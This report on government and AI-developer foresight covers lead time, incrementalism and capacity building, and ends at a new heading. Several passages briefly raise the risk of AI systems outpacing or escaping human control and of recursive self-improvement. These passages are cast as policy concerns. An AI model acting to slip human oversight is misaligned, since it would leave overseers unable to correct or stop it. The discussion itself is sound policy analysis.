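# How governments and AI developers anticipate and act on long-term risks from advanced AI

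## Foresight, inertia and the problem of lead time

Governments and AI developers prepare for risks from AI systems that do not exist yet. They ask for forecasts, write scenarios, rehearse crises and publish rules about what they will do if a system proves dangerous. It is much less clear how often this work changes their decisions.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He was relaying the view of the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. Its directors had given the warning the day before in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and said they were "highly uncertain" about it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,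 calls for global action*, Burnham wanted the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI, but conceded that the world could not wait until their November 2027 summit to act.

A minister can believe a warning like this and still do only what the department was already going to do. Even a minister who takes it seriously has to decide how to respond. In the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that leaders had a responsibility to act on the developers' own warnings, and that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He announced the testing institute the following month, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) recounts, so he acted on the warning without legislating early.

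### The main terms

Foresight is the organised study of possible futures to inform a present decision. It includes forecasting, scenarios and exercises, which serve different purposes. Suppose a government is worried about an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid.

A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is, or when it will happen, that someone can later score. A forecaster might put a 30% chance on such an attack causing a national blackout before the end of 2028. One forecast says little about the forecaster's accuracy, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. With a few hundred forecasts, a scorer can check whether about 30% of the events that the forecaster put at 30% happened.

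A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually without a probability attached. One scenario might follow the week of the blackout, and another might describe a 2028 in which defenders have the same AI tools as attackers and most attacks fail. Officials then test their existing plan against each scenario to see where it fails. A common method is to choose two large uncertainties, take two opposite outcomes for each, and write a scenario for each of the four combinations. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lists 25 possible disruptions between 2030 and 2050 for use in such work in its *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy*, and cautions that they are "not predictions".

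In a simulation exercise, participants play the decision-makers while the organisers feed them an invented sequence of events (the first outages, a false attribution, a call from an ally) and watch what they do. Horizon scanning comes before such exercises. The British Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) describes it as a systematic search for threats, emerging issues and opportunities beyond the parliamentary term. Much of the search is for weak signals, which look like noise until someone connects them with something else.

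Definitions of foresight vary. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) distinguishes futures work from forecasting, on the grounds that most forecasting models assume a fixed view of how the system operates and so become unreliable over longer periods. That is a fair criticism of economic models. But much of what ministers hear about AI comes as dates and probabilities, so a definition of foresight that excluded forecasts would leave out much of the subject.

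Institutional inertia is the tendency of an organisation to keep its existing policies and routines when circumstances change. It can occur even when people are diligent and sensible, because budgets, statutes and staff expertise developed around earlier problems, and changing them takes effort that somebody has to justify.

Transformative AI means AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human work. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, compares it to tracing a family tree, in which people ask an AI to create a better AI, its child, then ask the child for a child of its own, and so on. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities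 it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of ability that should trigger those steps. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that an early framework OpenAI published in 2023 already named self-improvement as something that could outpace the company's ability to react.

### Primary and secondary uncertainty

Some of these futures are much harder to prepare for than others, and the probability of the event is only part of the reason. Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist then at the RAND Corporation, distinguished two kinds of uncertainty in a footnote to *Prolegomena to Policy Sciences* (Dror, 1970). Under secondary uncertainty, people know the dimensions of the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Under primary uncertainty, they know nothing about what kinds of consequences to expect. He complained that the mathematical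 language of uncertainty does not distinguish between the two.

Loss of control over an autonomous AI system is mostly a case of secondary uncertainty. Experts can describe the outcome and theoretical pathways to it, but the House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK's upper house, says nobody knows how likely it is. A government can at least ask forecasters to estimate the probability, rehearse the event, and decide who would have the authority to shut down which systems.

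Uncertainty about what AI systems would be like after several rounds of recursive self-improvement is closer to primary uncertainty. Zittrain points out that developers might ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better" as well as to meet it, so systems a few generations later could differ greatly from any before them. No one can list the possible outcomes, so asking for the probability of each one doesn't help.

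Dror called this a continuum, and the AI examples fall at different points along it. The Lords Library says that both the likelihood and the impact of losing control are uncertain, which puts that case some way towards primary uncertainty. Different tools suit different parts of the continuum. Forecasting needs a question with defined answers. Dror thought that ordinary systems analysis, the structured comparison of options that RAND had developed, could not handle primary uncertainty because it requires some predictability in the alternatives. Scenarios and exercises can add to the list of possibilities, though no one can tell how many are still missing.

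### Acting before the effects are visible

The Collingridge dilemma is the standard account of why waiting, the obvious response to ignorance, makes a technology harder to change. It is named after David Collingridge, a British writer on the control of technology. A technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects. By the time the effects are plain, firms have invested in it, other systems depend on it and people have arranged their work around it. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, think AI may be the clearest case, since its social risks are hard to forecast until companies deploy it at scale, which is also when regulation becomes difficult. They also describe the "pacing problem", in which technology keeps changing during the several years it takes to enact a law.

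Lead time can mean the time between a usable warning and the harm, or the time a response takes. A response arrives in time only if the first is longer than the second. If a technology's ability doubles every $d$ months and a response takes $L$ months, the ability will have grown by a factor of $2^{L/d}$ by the time the response arrives.

AI capability is usually measured by the task horizon, the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. If horizons double every four months and a law takes 36 months from first proposal to taking effect, horizons will double nine times in that period, a 512-fold increase. A government that proposed a law when systems could do one-hour tasks would see it take effect when they could do 512-hour tasks, or about thirteen weeks of full-time work.

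This is an illustration and not a forecast. The law's 36 months is a round number, and the doubling time is unsettled. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, gave about seven months for general tasks, on measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. For cyber tasks, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI first found a doubling time of eight months, then by February 2026 one of under five, with the strongest models since then improving faster still. The answer is very sensitive to which of these is right:

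| Assumed doubling time | Doublings in 36 months | Growth | A one-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4.5 | about 23-fold | about 23 hours |
| 7 months | 5.1 | about 35-fold | just under a working week |
| 5 months | 7.2 | about 147-fold | nearly four working weeks |
| 4 months | 9 | 512-fold | about thirteen working weeks |

A three-month difference in the estimated doubling time (four months rather than seven) becomes a more than tenfold difference in the time horizon of the systems the law has to deal with. But a horizon 512 times longer doesn't make a system 512 times as dangerous, and whether the change matters depends on what the law covers. A rule that refers to what current models can do will become outdated, while a duty to report serious incidents may age quite well.

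The calculation is perhaps more useful in reverse. Suppose a government wants a law in force by the time AI systems can do a year's work unaided, or about 2,000 hours. If the length of task they can complete doubles every four months, the government has to start when they can do tasks of about four hours. If it doubles every seven months, the government can wait until they can do tasks of about 57 hours. Either way, it must start while AI systems are far less capable than the ones it is worried about, which is another example of the Collingridge dilemma.

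Recursive self-improvement would make this calculation unreliable, because the doubling time would itself shrink while the law was in preparation. Transformer cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, which estimated that automating AI research could speed up progress by a factor of between two and twenty. Even a factor of two would turn four months into two and nine doublings into eighteen, an increase of more than 260,000-fold. That number is mainly a sign that extrapolation has stopped being informative, and should not be taken seriously as a prediction. Uncertainty about the rate of progress, which had looked secondary, has become a primary uncertainty about what sort of systems there will be. Progress might equally slow down. Zittrain reports that some people see today's systems as pattern-matchers, ill-suited to the conceptual leaps that improvement needs, and he says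 that anyone with a firm timetable strikes him as "deluded or selling something".

A government that takes lead time seriously can start earlier, on weaker evidence. It can also shorten its response by doing some of the work in advance. This is the best argument for safety frameworks and exercises, because they let the people involved have part of the discussion beforehand. Fist, Khan and colleagues take this approach for the United States in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They are unsure that the benefits of slowing AI research would outweigh the drawbacks, but they argue that their preferred way of slowing it will be impossible later without preparation now. They therefore look for measures that have little downside even if automated AI research never becomes a serious risk. The remaining option is to slow the technology. In 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies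 asked for tools that would make this possible, though not yet for a slowdown itself, so that society would have "the option to buy time". The blogger Zvi reprints their request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Legislators can also ease the dilemma by writing laws that stay relevant for longer. The European Union tried to do this in its AI Act by regulating uses and effects in broad terms instead of naming particular techniques. In 2024, Ojanen and colleagues asked 29 European experts about this approach over two rounds. The panel largely agreed that whether AI rules stay relevant will depend more on practical implementation and enforcement than on their scope or technical detail. The panel was small and included hardly anyone from industry, but if it was right, the 36 months understates how long a response takes, because the response isn't complete until a regulator has the staff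 and the will to enforce the law.

### What foresight has to beat

None of this yet shows that deliberate foresight improves anything. Showing that would require comparing what a government or developer decided with foresight to the inertia baseline, which is what its existing routine would have produced.

Without foresight, organisations still notice trouble, usually late, and respond with the tools they have. *Anticipatory Governance* (2026), from the New Zealand think tank the McGuinness Institute, shows the paths with and without foresight side by side. On the first, somebody identifies a weak signal, explores it, agrees a strategy, acts, and then reviews the strategy against new evidence. The second begins with conventional intelligence and headlines, after which policymakers scramble while the risks multiply. But the second path also has a branch on which conventional actions work.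 When they would have worked, foresight adds little beyond an earlier start.

Nobody can observe what a government would have done without a warning. A cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry had forced services offline the week before Burnham spoke, and a government with no AI institute would very likely have ordered a review of its cyber defences anyway. It would therefore be a mistake to credit AISI's warning with that review. It is more reasonable to credit the warning with the push for an AI compact, though that is still a judgement. The Government Office for Science has good reason to promote its methods, yet it concedes in its toolkit that it will be hard to prove afterwards that futures work had a given effect. An earlier decision also isn't necessarily a better one, because a government that waited may have chosen well if the danger never arrives or arrives in another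 form.

A warning does good only if somebody is roughly right about the future, a decision-maker takes it in and decides differently because of it, and the different decision helps. No single kind of evidence covers all of these steps. Theory gives reasons to expect routine to cope or to fail, without showing how often either happens. Experimenters can give one group a foresight method and withhold it from another to see what routine would have produced, which can't otherwise be observed, but the participants seldom run departments or face elections. Forecast records show who was right and by how much, though even a perfectly accurate forecast may have gone unread. Exercises put people who do run departments under something like real pressure, usually with no comparison group and never with real consequences. Only case studies follow actual decisions to actual results. They have no control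 group, and researchers write them knowing the outcome, which makes the warnings that came true look clearer than they were at the time.

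## The case for small steps and the case for redesigning policymaking

Political scientists were arguing about whether routine can cope with change long before anyone asked this about AI. In 1959 Charles Lindblom, an American political economist, published what is probably still the best defence of routine. Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964, and then began designing a better way for governments to make policy.

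### Why Lindblom recommended small steps

*The Science of "Muddling" Through* (Lindblom, 1959) begins with an official who has to set policy on inflation. In practice, he tries to keep prices level, perhaps considers unemployment, ignores most other values, and compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. The textbook method, which nobody could actually follow, would have him list every value at stake, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one is worth giving up for another. He would then list every possible policy, from abolishing prices and markets to removing all public controls, use economic theory to compare them, and pick the one with the highest score.

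Lindblom thought this was the better procedure as well as the usual one, because officials can analyze only so much. An official considering a small change already knows roughly what the existing policy does, so he only has to predict the difference. According to *Muddling Through*, a University of Utah summary of the article, the official leaves out important outcomes, alternatives and values. Lindblom accepted those omissions because an official who tries to consider everything has to rely heavily on theory, which is least reliable for policies nobody has tried.

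People also disagree about goals, and most can't rank their own. A minister may not know how much economic growth she would give up for better protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks, but still know which of two bills she prefers. Lindblom argues that she works out her values by choosing between policies, so she can't settle them beforehand.

When people disagree about goals, nobody can show that a policy is the best way to reach them. Lindblom instead tests a policy by whether people agree on the policy itself. For example, a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents could draw support from one person who fears losing control of AI systems, another who cares about fraud, and a developer who would like one national rule instead of fifty state ones. They can all support the law without deciding which of them is right about AI.

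Small changes also limit the harm from mistakes. Officials see the result, adjust the policy, and expect to return to the same problem many times. If one agency overlooks something, someone else usually complains. As *Assessing incrementalism* recounts, Lindblom argued that every important interest has a watchdog, and that bargaining among these watchdogs accounts for more of society's values than any planner could.

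The watchdog claim is doubtful for long-term risks. People whom a future AI system might harm have little reason to lobby about it today, and some of them haven't been born. They have some advocates, including the AI company employees who asked for tools to slow development, but a developer with a product to release next month has a much more immediate reason to lobby.

### When small steps stop working

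Dror replied to Lindblom in a 1964 article, *Muddling Through: Science or Inertia?* He accepted that governments often behave as Lindblom described, but thought small steps were good advice only if present policy already gave tolerable results and if both the problem and the means of dealing with it stayed much the same from one round of policymaking to the next. A slight improvement on a very bad policy still leaves a bad policy, and past experience is a poor guide when the problem or the available means have changed. He also worried that officials would treat Lindblom's article as a scientific excuse for inertia.

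Present AI policy has given tolerable results so far, in that no catastrophe has happened, but it is unclear how much credit the policy deserves. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) point to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. They think a company could have released a similarly capable model to the public without warning and probably broken no law. If so, people were relying on a developer's good judgement. A tolerable record is also weak evidence about a harm that would arrive all at once. Governments can learn only from mistakes they notice and survive, and they might not notice or survive losing control of a powerful AI system.

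The problem also keeps changing. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, R1, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That sum leaves out earlier experiments and salaries, so the gap between DeepSeek's costs and the threshold is smaller than it looks. Winter and Bullock conclude that if the bill had become law, the threshold would already have been more or less obsolete, and legislators would have needed a new bill to change it.

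Institutions also find it hard to believe in exponential growth. Winter and Bullock give the example of the International Energy Agency, which predicted for over a decade that solar power would level off or decline while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year, enough to multiply ninefold in ten years. But some AI problems are fairly stable. When an employer uses software to discriminate, it is still employment discrimination, which courts have dealt with for decades.

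Governments can both gain and lose ways to control AI. British officials gained one in 2023, when Britain set up its AISI. But if a foreign government steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, no later rule at home will get them back. If a cautious official had put off better security for a year and the theft happened in that time, a decision that seemed small and reversible would have had irreversible consequences.

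So small steps look adequate for the familiar harms, but much less so where capabilities advance suddenly or losses are permanent. This doesn't show that large steps would do better. Officials who can't predict the effects of a small change can't predict those of a large one either, and large mistakes do more harm. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, the US government's attempt to act early on home taping. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. They think the same government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight. Two examples picked by opponents of early regulation can't settle the matter, but they show how early regulation can go wrong.

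### What later work added

Lindblom returned to the argument in 1979, in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, pointing out that small steps needn't mean slow change. A quick series of them can alter a policy more than an occasional grand reform, partly because each one provokes less opposition. Suppose a regulator lowers a limit by 10% every three months. After two years the limit is $0.9^8$, or about 43%, of its original level, a year before a law that takes three years would come into force. But the regulator must first have been given the power to change the limit four times a year.

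He also conceded that bargaining among interests isn't fair, because business has advantages that other groups lack. This further weakens the watchdog argument, particularly in an industry that a few very rich companies dominate.

Jonathan Bendor, a political scientist at Stanford, turned Lindblom's informal theory into a mathematical one in *A Model of Muddling Through* (1995) and checked what followed from it. Lindblom had claimed that it helps to attack the same problem repeatedly and to have several decision-makers working on it. Bendor found that whether this is true depends on the kind of conflict between the people involved. He also found that Lindblom's best-known claim, that officials should search among policies close to the present one, is invalid in many realistic settings.

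A toy calculation, much simpler than Bendor's model, shows how having several agencies can help a government find an error but make it harder to fix when their interests conflict. Suppose four agencies each have an independent 30% chance of spotting a flaw in a policy. The chance that at least one of them spots it is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%. Now give each agency a veto, and suppose each has an independent 30% chance of blocking a good correction because the agency would lose money or staff. The correction survives with probability $0.7^4$, or 24%.

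Making small changes to the present policy can also fail because some policies are useless until they reach a certain size. A licensing system for AI models might achieve little until the regulator has enough engineers to run it. An official who works in small steps would try an understaffed version, see it fail, and return to the previous policy.

In a separate formal model, Callander (2008) found that trial and error can get stuck even without special interests, hidden information or officials pursuing their own ends. An unlucky sequence of results can be enough to make people settle for a policy they already know. This can happen only when there are at least three policies to choose from, so models with two options can't show it. For the inertia baseline, this means a government can be stuck on a poor policy even if nobody has captured it.

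Two decades after his first model, Bendor judged in *Incrementalism* (2015) that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning had held up well. Evidence about the limits of individual reasoning and how conflict shapes policy had grown stronger since 1959. Scholars now rarely discuss Lindblom's recommendations as a single strategy, but computer scientists and operations researchers routinely use their main parts. They often combine these with optimisation, which belongs to the comprehensive method Lindblom rejected.

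### The policy sciences

Dror wanted governments to examine how they choose their methods. Harold Lasswell, an American political scientist, had proposed the "policy sciences" in 1951 as a field that would apply many disciplines to public decisions. In his *Prolegomena* of 1970, Dror wrote that researchers had since developed many of the components, such as game theory and operations research, but that the field hardly existed. He compared the field he envisioned to medicine, but admitted that doctors have clearer criteria for sickness in a patient than anyone has for sickness in a society.

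The new field's distinctive subject would be metapolicy, or "policies on policies". For example, a speed limit is a policy, while a rule about who sets speed limits, what evidence they must consider and how often they must review the limits is a metapolicy. California's legislators made a metapolicy choice when they wrote the $100 million threshold into SB 1047. Earlier versions of the bill had a definition that a regulator could have updated more easily. Winter and Bullock think the legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure start-ups that the law would affect only very large businesses. That was a reasonable political compromise, but it would have made the law harder to correct.

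Dror thought systems analysis failed on complex social problems in eight ways, and its trouble with primary uncertainty was only one of them. Suppose a ministry asks analysts which of three AI testing schemes would prevent the most harm per pound. The analysts compare the three schemes but don't invent a fourth. They need numbers for the main variables. They take institutions as given, even if the real obstacle is that no agency could run any of the schemes, and they ignore whether a coalition could pass one. They struggle to account for people who act from ideology or a wish for martyrdom, who may be the people likely to misuse a model. They leave basic values unexamined. Finally, they adopt a standard attitude to risk and discount rate without treating either as a choice. Dror conceded that the pioneers of systems analysis knew about these faults, but said his list was, if anything, too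 mild about the studies they actually produced.

Dror's remedies went well beyond better analysis. He proposed that an independent body audit the results of legislation every five years and that "look-out" units throughout government study the future. He had already argued in *Futures in Government* (Dror, 1968) that organisations that deal with present and future problems together put the present ones first. Elected politicians would get sabbaticals so that they could learn about long-range trends and question analysts' work more critically. Dror also proposed social experiments, protection for unconventional thinkers, and research organisations serving legislatures or the public as well as the central government. Some of this sounds less radical now, and several governments have since set up foresight units.

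A look-out unit can still do good work that nobody uses. In *A Policy Sciences View of Future Studies*, Dror (1970) named four conditions for a study to be used: it must bear on policy, people must find it credible, someone must be able to turn it into a form policymakers can use, and there must be demand for it within the policymaking system. The unit can work on the first three by itself but has much less control over the fourth.

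In *Some Normative Implications of a Systems View of Policymaking*, Dror (1968) argued that reforms would fail if made one at a time, partly because policymaking is a system whose parts adjust to one another. If a reform is too small, the other parts neutralise it, as when officials turn a new planning method into an empty ritual. A small reform can even do harm by making government more efficient, because inefficiency protects a society from some of its government's foolish decisions. Dror therefore thought that reforms had to be made together and reach a critical mass. He offered ten proposals, and added an eleventh, systematic metapolicymaking, when he revised the paper in 1969. He wrote that an overall improvement of "ten per cent" would be a tremendous achievement.

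A recent American case fits the theory fairly well. Under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies building the most advanced AI systems report their safety test results and security measures to the government. Winter and Bullock estimate that this would have required roughly one email every few months from each of about five companies, and say that the companies didn't object to the basic idea. The government still abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

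But Dror never measured where the critical mass lies, so the claim is hard to test. When a reform fails, its supporters can always say that there wasn't enough of it. Edward Banfield, a political scientist and fierce critic of policy science, reports in *Policy Science as Metaphysical Madness* that US federal agencies spent about $235 million on applied social science research in 1965 and almost $1 billion in 1975. Dror could reply that research had grown while the rest of the system stayed the same if policy got no better, or that the system had passed the threshold if it did. A more useful test would compare a foresight unit that only publishes reports with one whose findings force a minister to review a policy. On Dror's theory, the first should change very few decisions.

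### Binding limits now, or capacity first

Dror listed eight dimensions of policy strategy on which a government should choose deliberately. Only one of them is whether to change policy in small steps or large ones, and he complained that Lindblom had considered a narrow range of the choices. The other seven help to show what people disagree about in AI policy.

A law could bind AI developers now by forbidding them to train models above a set capability level until they have proved the models safe. Winter and Bullock propose a different strategy, which they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the ability to regulate well later. They would collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, help companies guard their model weights and hire many more experts. The strategy is radical because Winter and Bullock would have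 governments spend almost without limit on it. They argue that the stakes are high enough to justify even a 95% chance of wasting the money.

Neither Dror nor Winter and Bullock placed these policies on his dimensions. The placements below are one reading, and some are debatable.

| Dror's dimension | Binding limits now | Capacity first |
|---|---|---|
| Pure or mixed strategy | Pure: the same restriction on every model above the line | Mixed: firm duties to share information, a light touch elsewhere |
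| Incremental or innovative | Innovative: ends developers' freedom to train what they like | Incremental in law, innovative in spending |
| High or low risk | Risks losing benefits to make catastrophe less likely | Risks acting too late to avoid a costly mistaken rule |
| Comprehensive or shock | Shock: pushes hard on one point, the training of new models | Comprehensive: many modest measures that support each other |
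| Sequential or extended | Extended: legislators work out the rule in advance | Mostly sequential: officials decide as they learn more |
| Concrete goals or capacities | A concrete goal: no unproven models above the line | Capacities to pursue goals that nobody has set yet |
| Positive goals or avoiding the worst | Avoiding the worst | Avoiding the worst and keeping the benefits |
| Time preference | Gives up benefits now for safety later | Gives up public money now for safety later |

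The two policies have more in common than the debate about them suggests. Both require sacrifices now for safety later, and a government would need most of the capacity measures to enforce a limit. Winter and Bullock say that people who favour stricter rules should also support their proposals. Capacity building does very well on Lindblom's test, which judges a policy by whether people agree on it.

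The main question is whether a government that waits will still be able to act. Winter and Bullock argue for starting early because recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible powers take years. A supporter of binding limits can argue that those take years too. In 2023 the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law, and more technical expertise at an agency wouldn't have made it legislate faster. Winter and Bullock propose that legislators grant flexible powers in advance, including rules that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs. But they stop short of radically expanding emergency powers, because governments could abuse them. In a fast crisis, officials might therefore understand the danger well but lack the authority to stop it.

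Binding limits have the opposite weakness of being hard to change. Once a government has committed to a way of regulating, a limit on the wrong quantity can stay in force long after that quantity has stopped tracking danger. Research might also continue in authoritarian states. Winter and Bullock add that sweeping restrictions have no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. This is a fair political judgement, but it doesn't show that the restrictions would be bad.

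Which approach is better depends largely on how quickly and visibly dangerous capabilities develop. If they develop over several years and testers can see them coming, building capacity first looks clearly better because the eventual rules will be better informed. If they appear within a few months, perhaps inside a company that hasn't released the system, existing limits may be the only ones in place in time.

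### Who decides which risks are acceptable

Redesigning government around better analysis gives experts more influence, and some of Dror's proposals seem to invite rule by experts. He suggested certain policy units might have a constitutional duty to present their recommendations to elected bodies and the public. He also said governments would have to consider suitable academic qualifications for senior politicians.

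Dror rejected "scientocracy", or rule by scientists. He wrote that judging and promoting values is the business of politics, and that policy scientists should work within the values a society already has. He thought better analysis would strengthen politicians, because they would see the alternatives more clearly and better control how officials carried out their decisions.

This answer assumes that experts can separate facts from values. Suppose testers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new AI model will help someone carry out a major attack. They may be best placed to make that estimate, but they have no special authority on whether a country should accept the risk in return for faster medical research. Even the estimate depends on a judgement about what counts as a major attack. Dror himself had complained that analysts build attitudes to risk and time into their work without acknowledging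 them.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp took the criticism further in *Democratising Risk* (2021), a paper on how researchers study threats to humanity's survival. They argued that a small and unrepresentative group dominated the field, and that its leading approach rested on a moral outlook most people don't share. That outlook places great value on technological progress and on very large future populations, so someone who holds it may consider it an existential catastrophe if the world stays peaceful but never develops advanced technology. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to use a wider range of methods, and wanted decisions about which risks to take to be made democratically.

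Democratic control also has problems. Future people can't vote, somebody still has to produce the 1 in 1,000 figure, and the process can be slow. Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility and democratic legitimacy are often in tension, since an agency can update a rule faster if it skips public consultation, but the public then has no say. They want elected bodies to supervise the agencies, and argue that an unprepared government is more likely to do something drastic and undemocratic in an emergency. But a legislative committee can only supervise what it understands, and AI agencies would know far more than most committees. This is a decent argument for Dror's sabbaticals, provided that better-informed politicians would use what they learned for the public's benefit. Dror later doubted that they would.

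## What leaders are assumed to want

People who recommend foresight usually assume that leaders want what is best for the public and only need to know more. That is probably true of some leaders, but others mainly want to win an election or beat a rival, and some decisions result from an organisation's routines without anyone specifically wanting them.

Suppose testers tell a prime minister that there is a 10% chance that criminals will use AI to black out the country within three years. The blackout would cost £50 billion, and spending £2 billion on the grid now would prevent it. Whether she acts on the warning depends on her motives.

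### A public-spirited leader who lacks knowledge

Suppose the prime minister wants to do the best for the country, and before the warning she put the chance of a blackout at 1%. Her expected loss was £0.5 billion, so £2 billion of protection looked like a waste. The warning raises her estimate to 10% and the expected loss to £5 billion, so she pays for the protection, which leaves the country £3 billion better off on average. If she had already put the chance at 6%, she would have paid for it without the warning. A forecast is useful to her only if it might move her estimate across the break-even point of 4%.

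A standard result in decision theory is that free information can't make a leader like this worse off on average, because she can always ignore it. The result holds only if she interprets the information correctly and nobody else changes their behaviour because she has it. Much of the case for foresight units depends on this result, whether or not their supporters realise it.

Some evidence suggests that ignorance isn't the main problem. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, civil society and companies. Most doubted that existing policies could cope with a catastrophe, and several thought governments would do better only after a disaster of some size. One interviewee who had written AI policy wasn't sure what the response to a big international AI crisis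 would be. Since these people already knew that preparation was inadequate, telling them so would have achieved little.

The researchers interviewed a small sample, recruited partly through their own contacts, in 2019 and 2020, well before most politicians paid attention to AI. These officials may also have known much more than the ministers above them. But Nathan and Hyams were right to ask whether the problem comes from deeper features of politics, such as built-in incentives for short-term thinking. If it does, a new foresight unit won't solve most of it.

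### A leader who wants to be re-elected

Now suppose the prime minister mainly wants to win an election in two years. She may fully believe the 10% figure. But the £2 billion has to come from something voters notice, and if the protection works, they won't see what it prevented.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters give presidents a reason to prepare for disasters. For the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, they collected data from almost every US county on the incumbent party's vote share, the damage from natural disasters, and federal disaster spending over the three years before each election. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences. They then estimated how the vote changed with each kind of spending, controlling for the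 damage itself, the party's previous result in the county, lasting differences between counties, and anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

Voters rewarded relief spending: when it rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra estimated that one extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the estimate was slightly negative. Healy and Malhotra could confidently reject the possibility that voters reward the two kinds of spending equally, so the lack of a detectable effect wasn't simply due to a shortage of data.

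Preparedness also seemed to be excellent value. A 1% increase in preparedness spending cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next election cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 within four years. Savings in later cycles brought the total to about $15 per dollar, after allowing for interest and for defences wearing out. Yet the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average over projects that officials chose to fund, presumably the most urgent ones, so the next project would probably save less.

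Who received the money affected voters' response much more than when it was spent. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals. Just 0.4% of preparedness spending did so, which is too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness spending that was paid directly to them. Impatience and short memories don't explain the data very well. Money spent in the year before an election had about the same effect as money spent over three years, and voters ignored even preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term.

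Voters sometimes care about preparation, particularly after a disaster. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, when the question asked for a single top concern, only 2% of voters named them. Under Project Impact, a more encouraging case, the federal government gave 57 communities grants to prepare for disasters and worked openly with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the president's party gained 1.9% more in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways.

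If the prime minister wants votes, a better forecast may only help her plan the relief effort. She might even prefer not to commission one, since ignoring a published warning would look terrible if a blackout followed. That is a reason to publish forecasts as well as brief leaders on them, because a leader who wants votes could lose them by ignoring a public warning.

Politicians may also be wrong about what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who argued in 2022 that voters are more interested in funding preparedness than legislators think. If so, some leaders need better information about voters more than about disasters. However, Healy and Malhotra measured votes, and people can favour flood defences without changing their vote because of them.

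Even voters who like preparation might care less about it when the benefits are far away. Jacobs and Matthews (2008), in *Does Timing Matter?*, tested this by presenting 1,067 American adults with an invented reform of Social Security, the public pension system. Everyone read that the system would run into financial trouble, and that a modest tax rise and benefit cut now would avoid much larger ones later. Jacobs and Matthews randomly assigned each participant to read that the trouble was 5, 10 or 40 years away.

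On a scale from 0 to 1, support was 0.101 lower when the benefits were 40 years away than when they were 5 years away. This moderate difference is about as large as the one associated with having a college degree. A real 40-year delay might have a larger effect, because the typical person in the 40-year group still thought the trouble would start in about 20 years. People who trusted the government to use money wisely showed no detectable preference for earlier benefits, while people who distrusted it cared a lot about the delay. The researchers couldn't assign trust at random, so something else about trusting people might explain the difference.

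In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) concluded from survey data that people discount future benefits largely because they doubt that a policy will work and that later politicians will stick to it. They found little evidence of simple impatience. This is fairly good news for foresight, since a credible forecast or a protected fund can reduce doubt but can't do much about impatience.

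Neither pair of researchers studied AI, and their findings could apply more or less strongly to it. Floods happen often enough for Healy and Malhotra to count the damage, but nobody has a comparable record for loss of control over an AI system. Voters in the Social Security experiment considered paying the cost themselves, while the cost of an AI safety rule might fall mostly on a few companies, so voters might mind it less. The harm from AI could also arrive within one term of office instead of in 40 years. But people are much less certain about AI than about pensions, and uncertainty seems to be what put off voters in the experiment. The two studies show that a leader can have electoral reasons to neglect preparation, but not how strong those reasons are for AI.

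### A leader who is racing a rival

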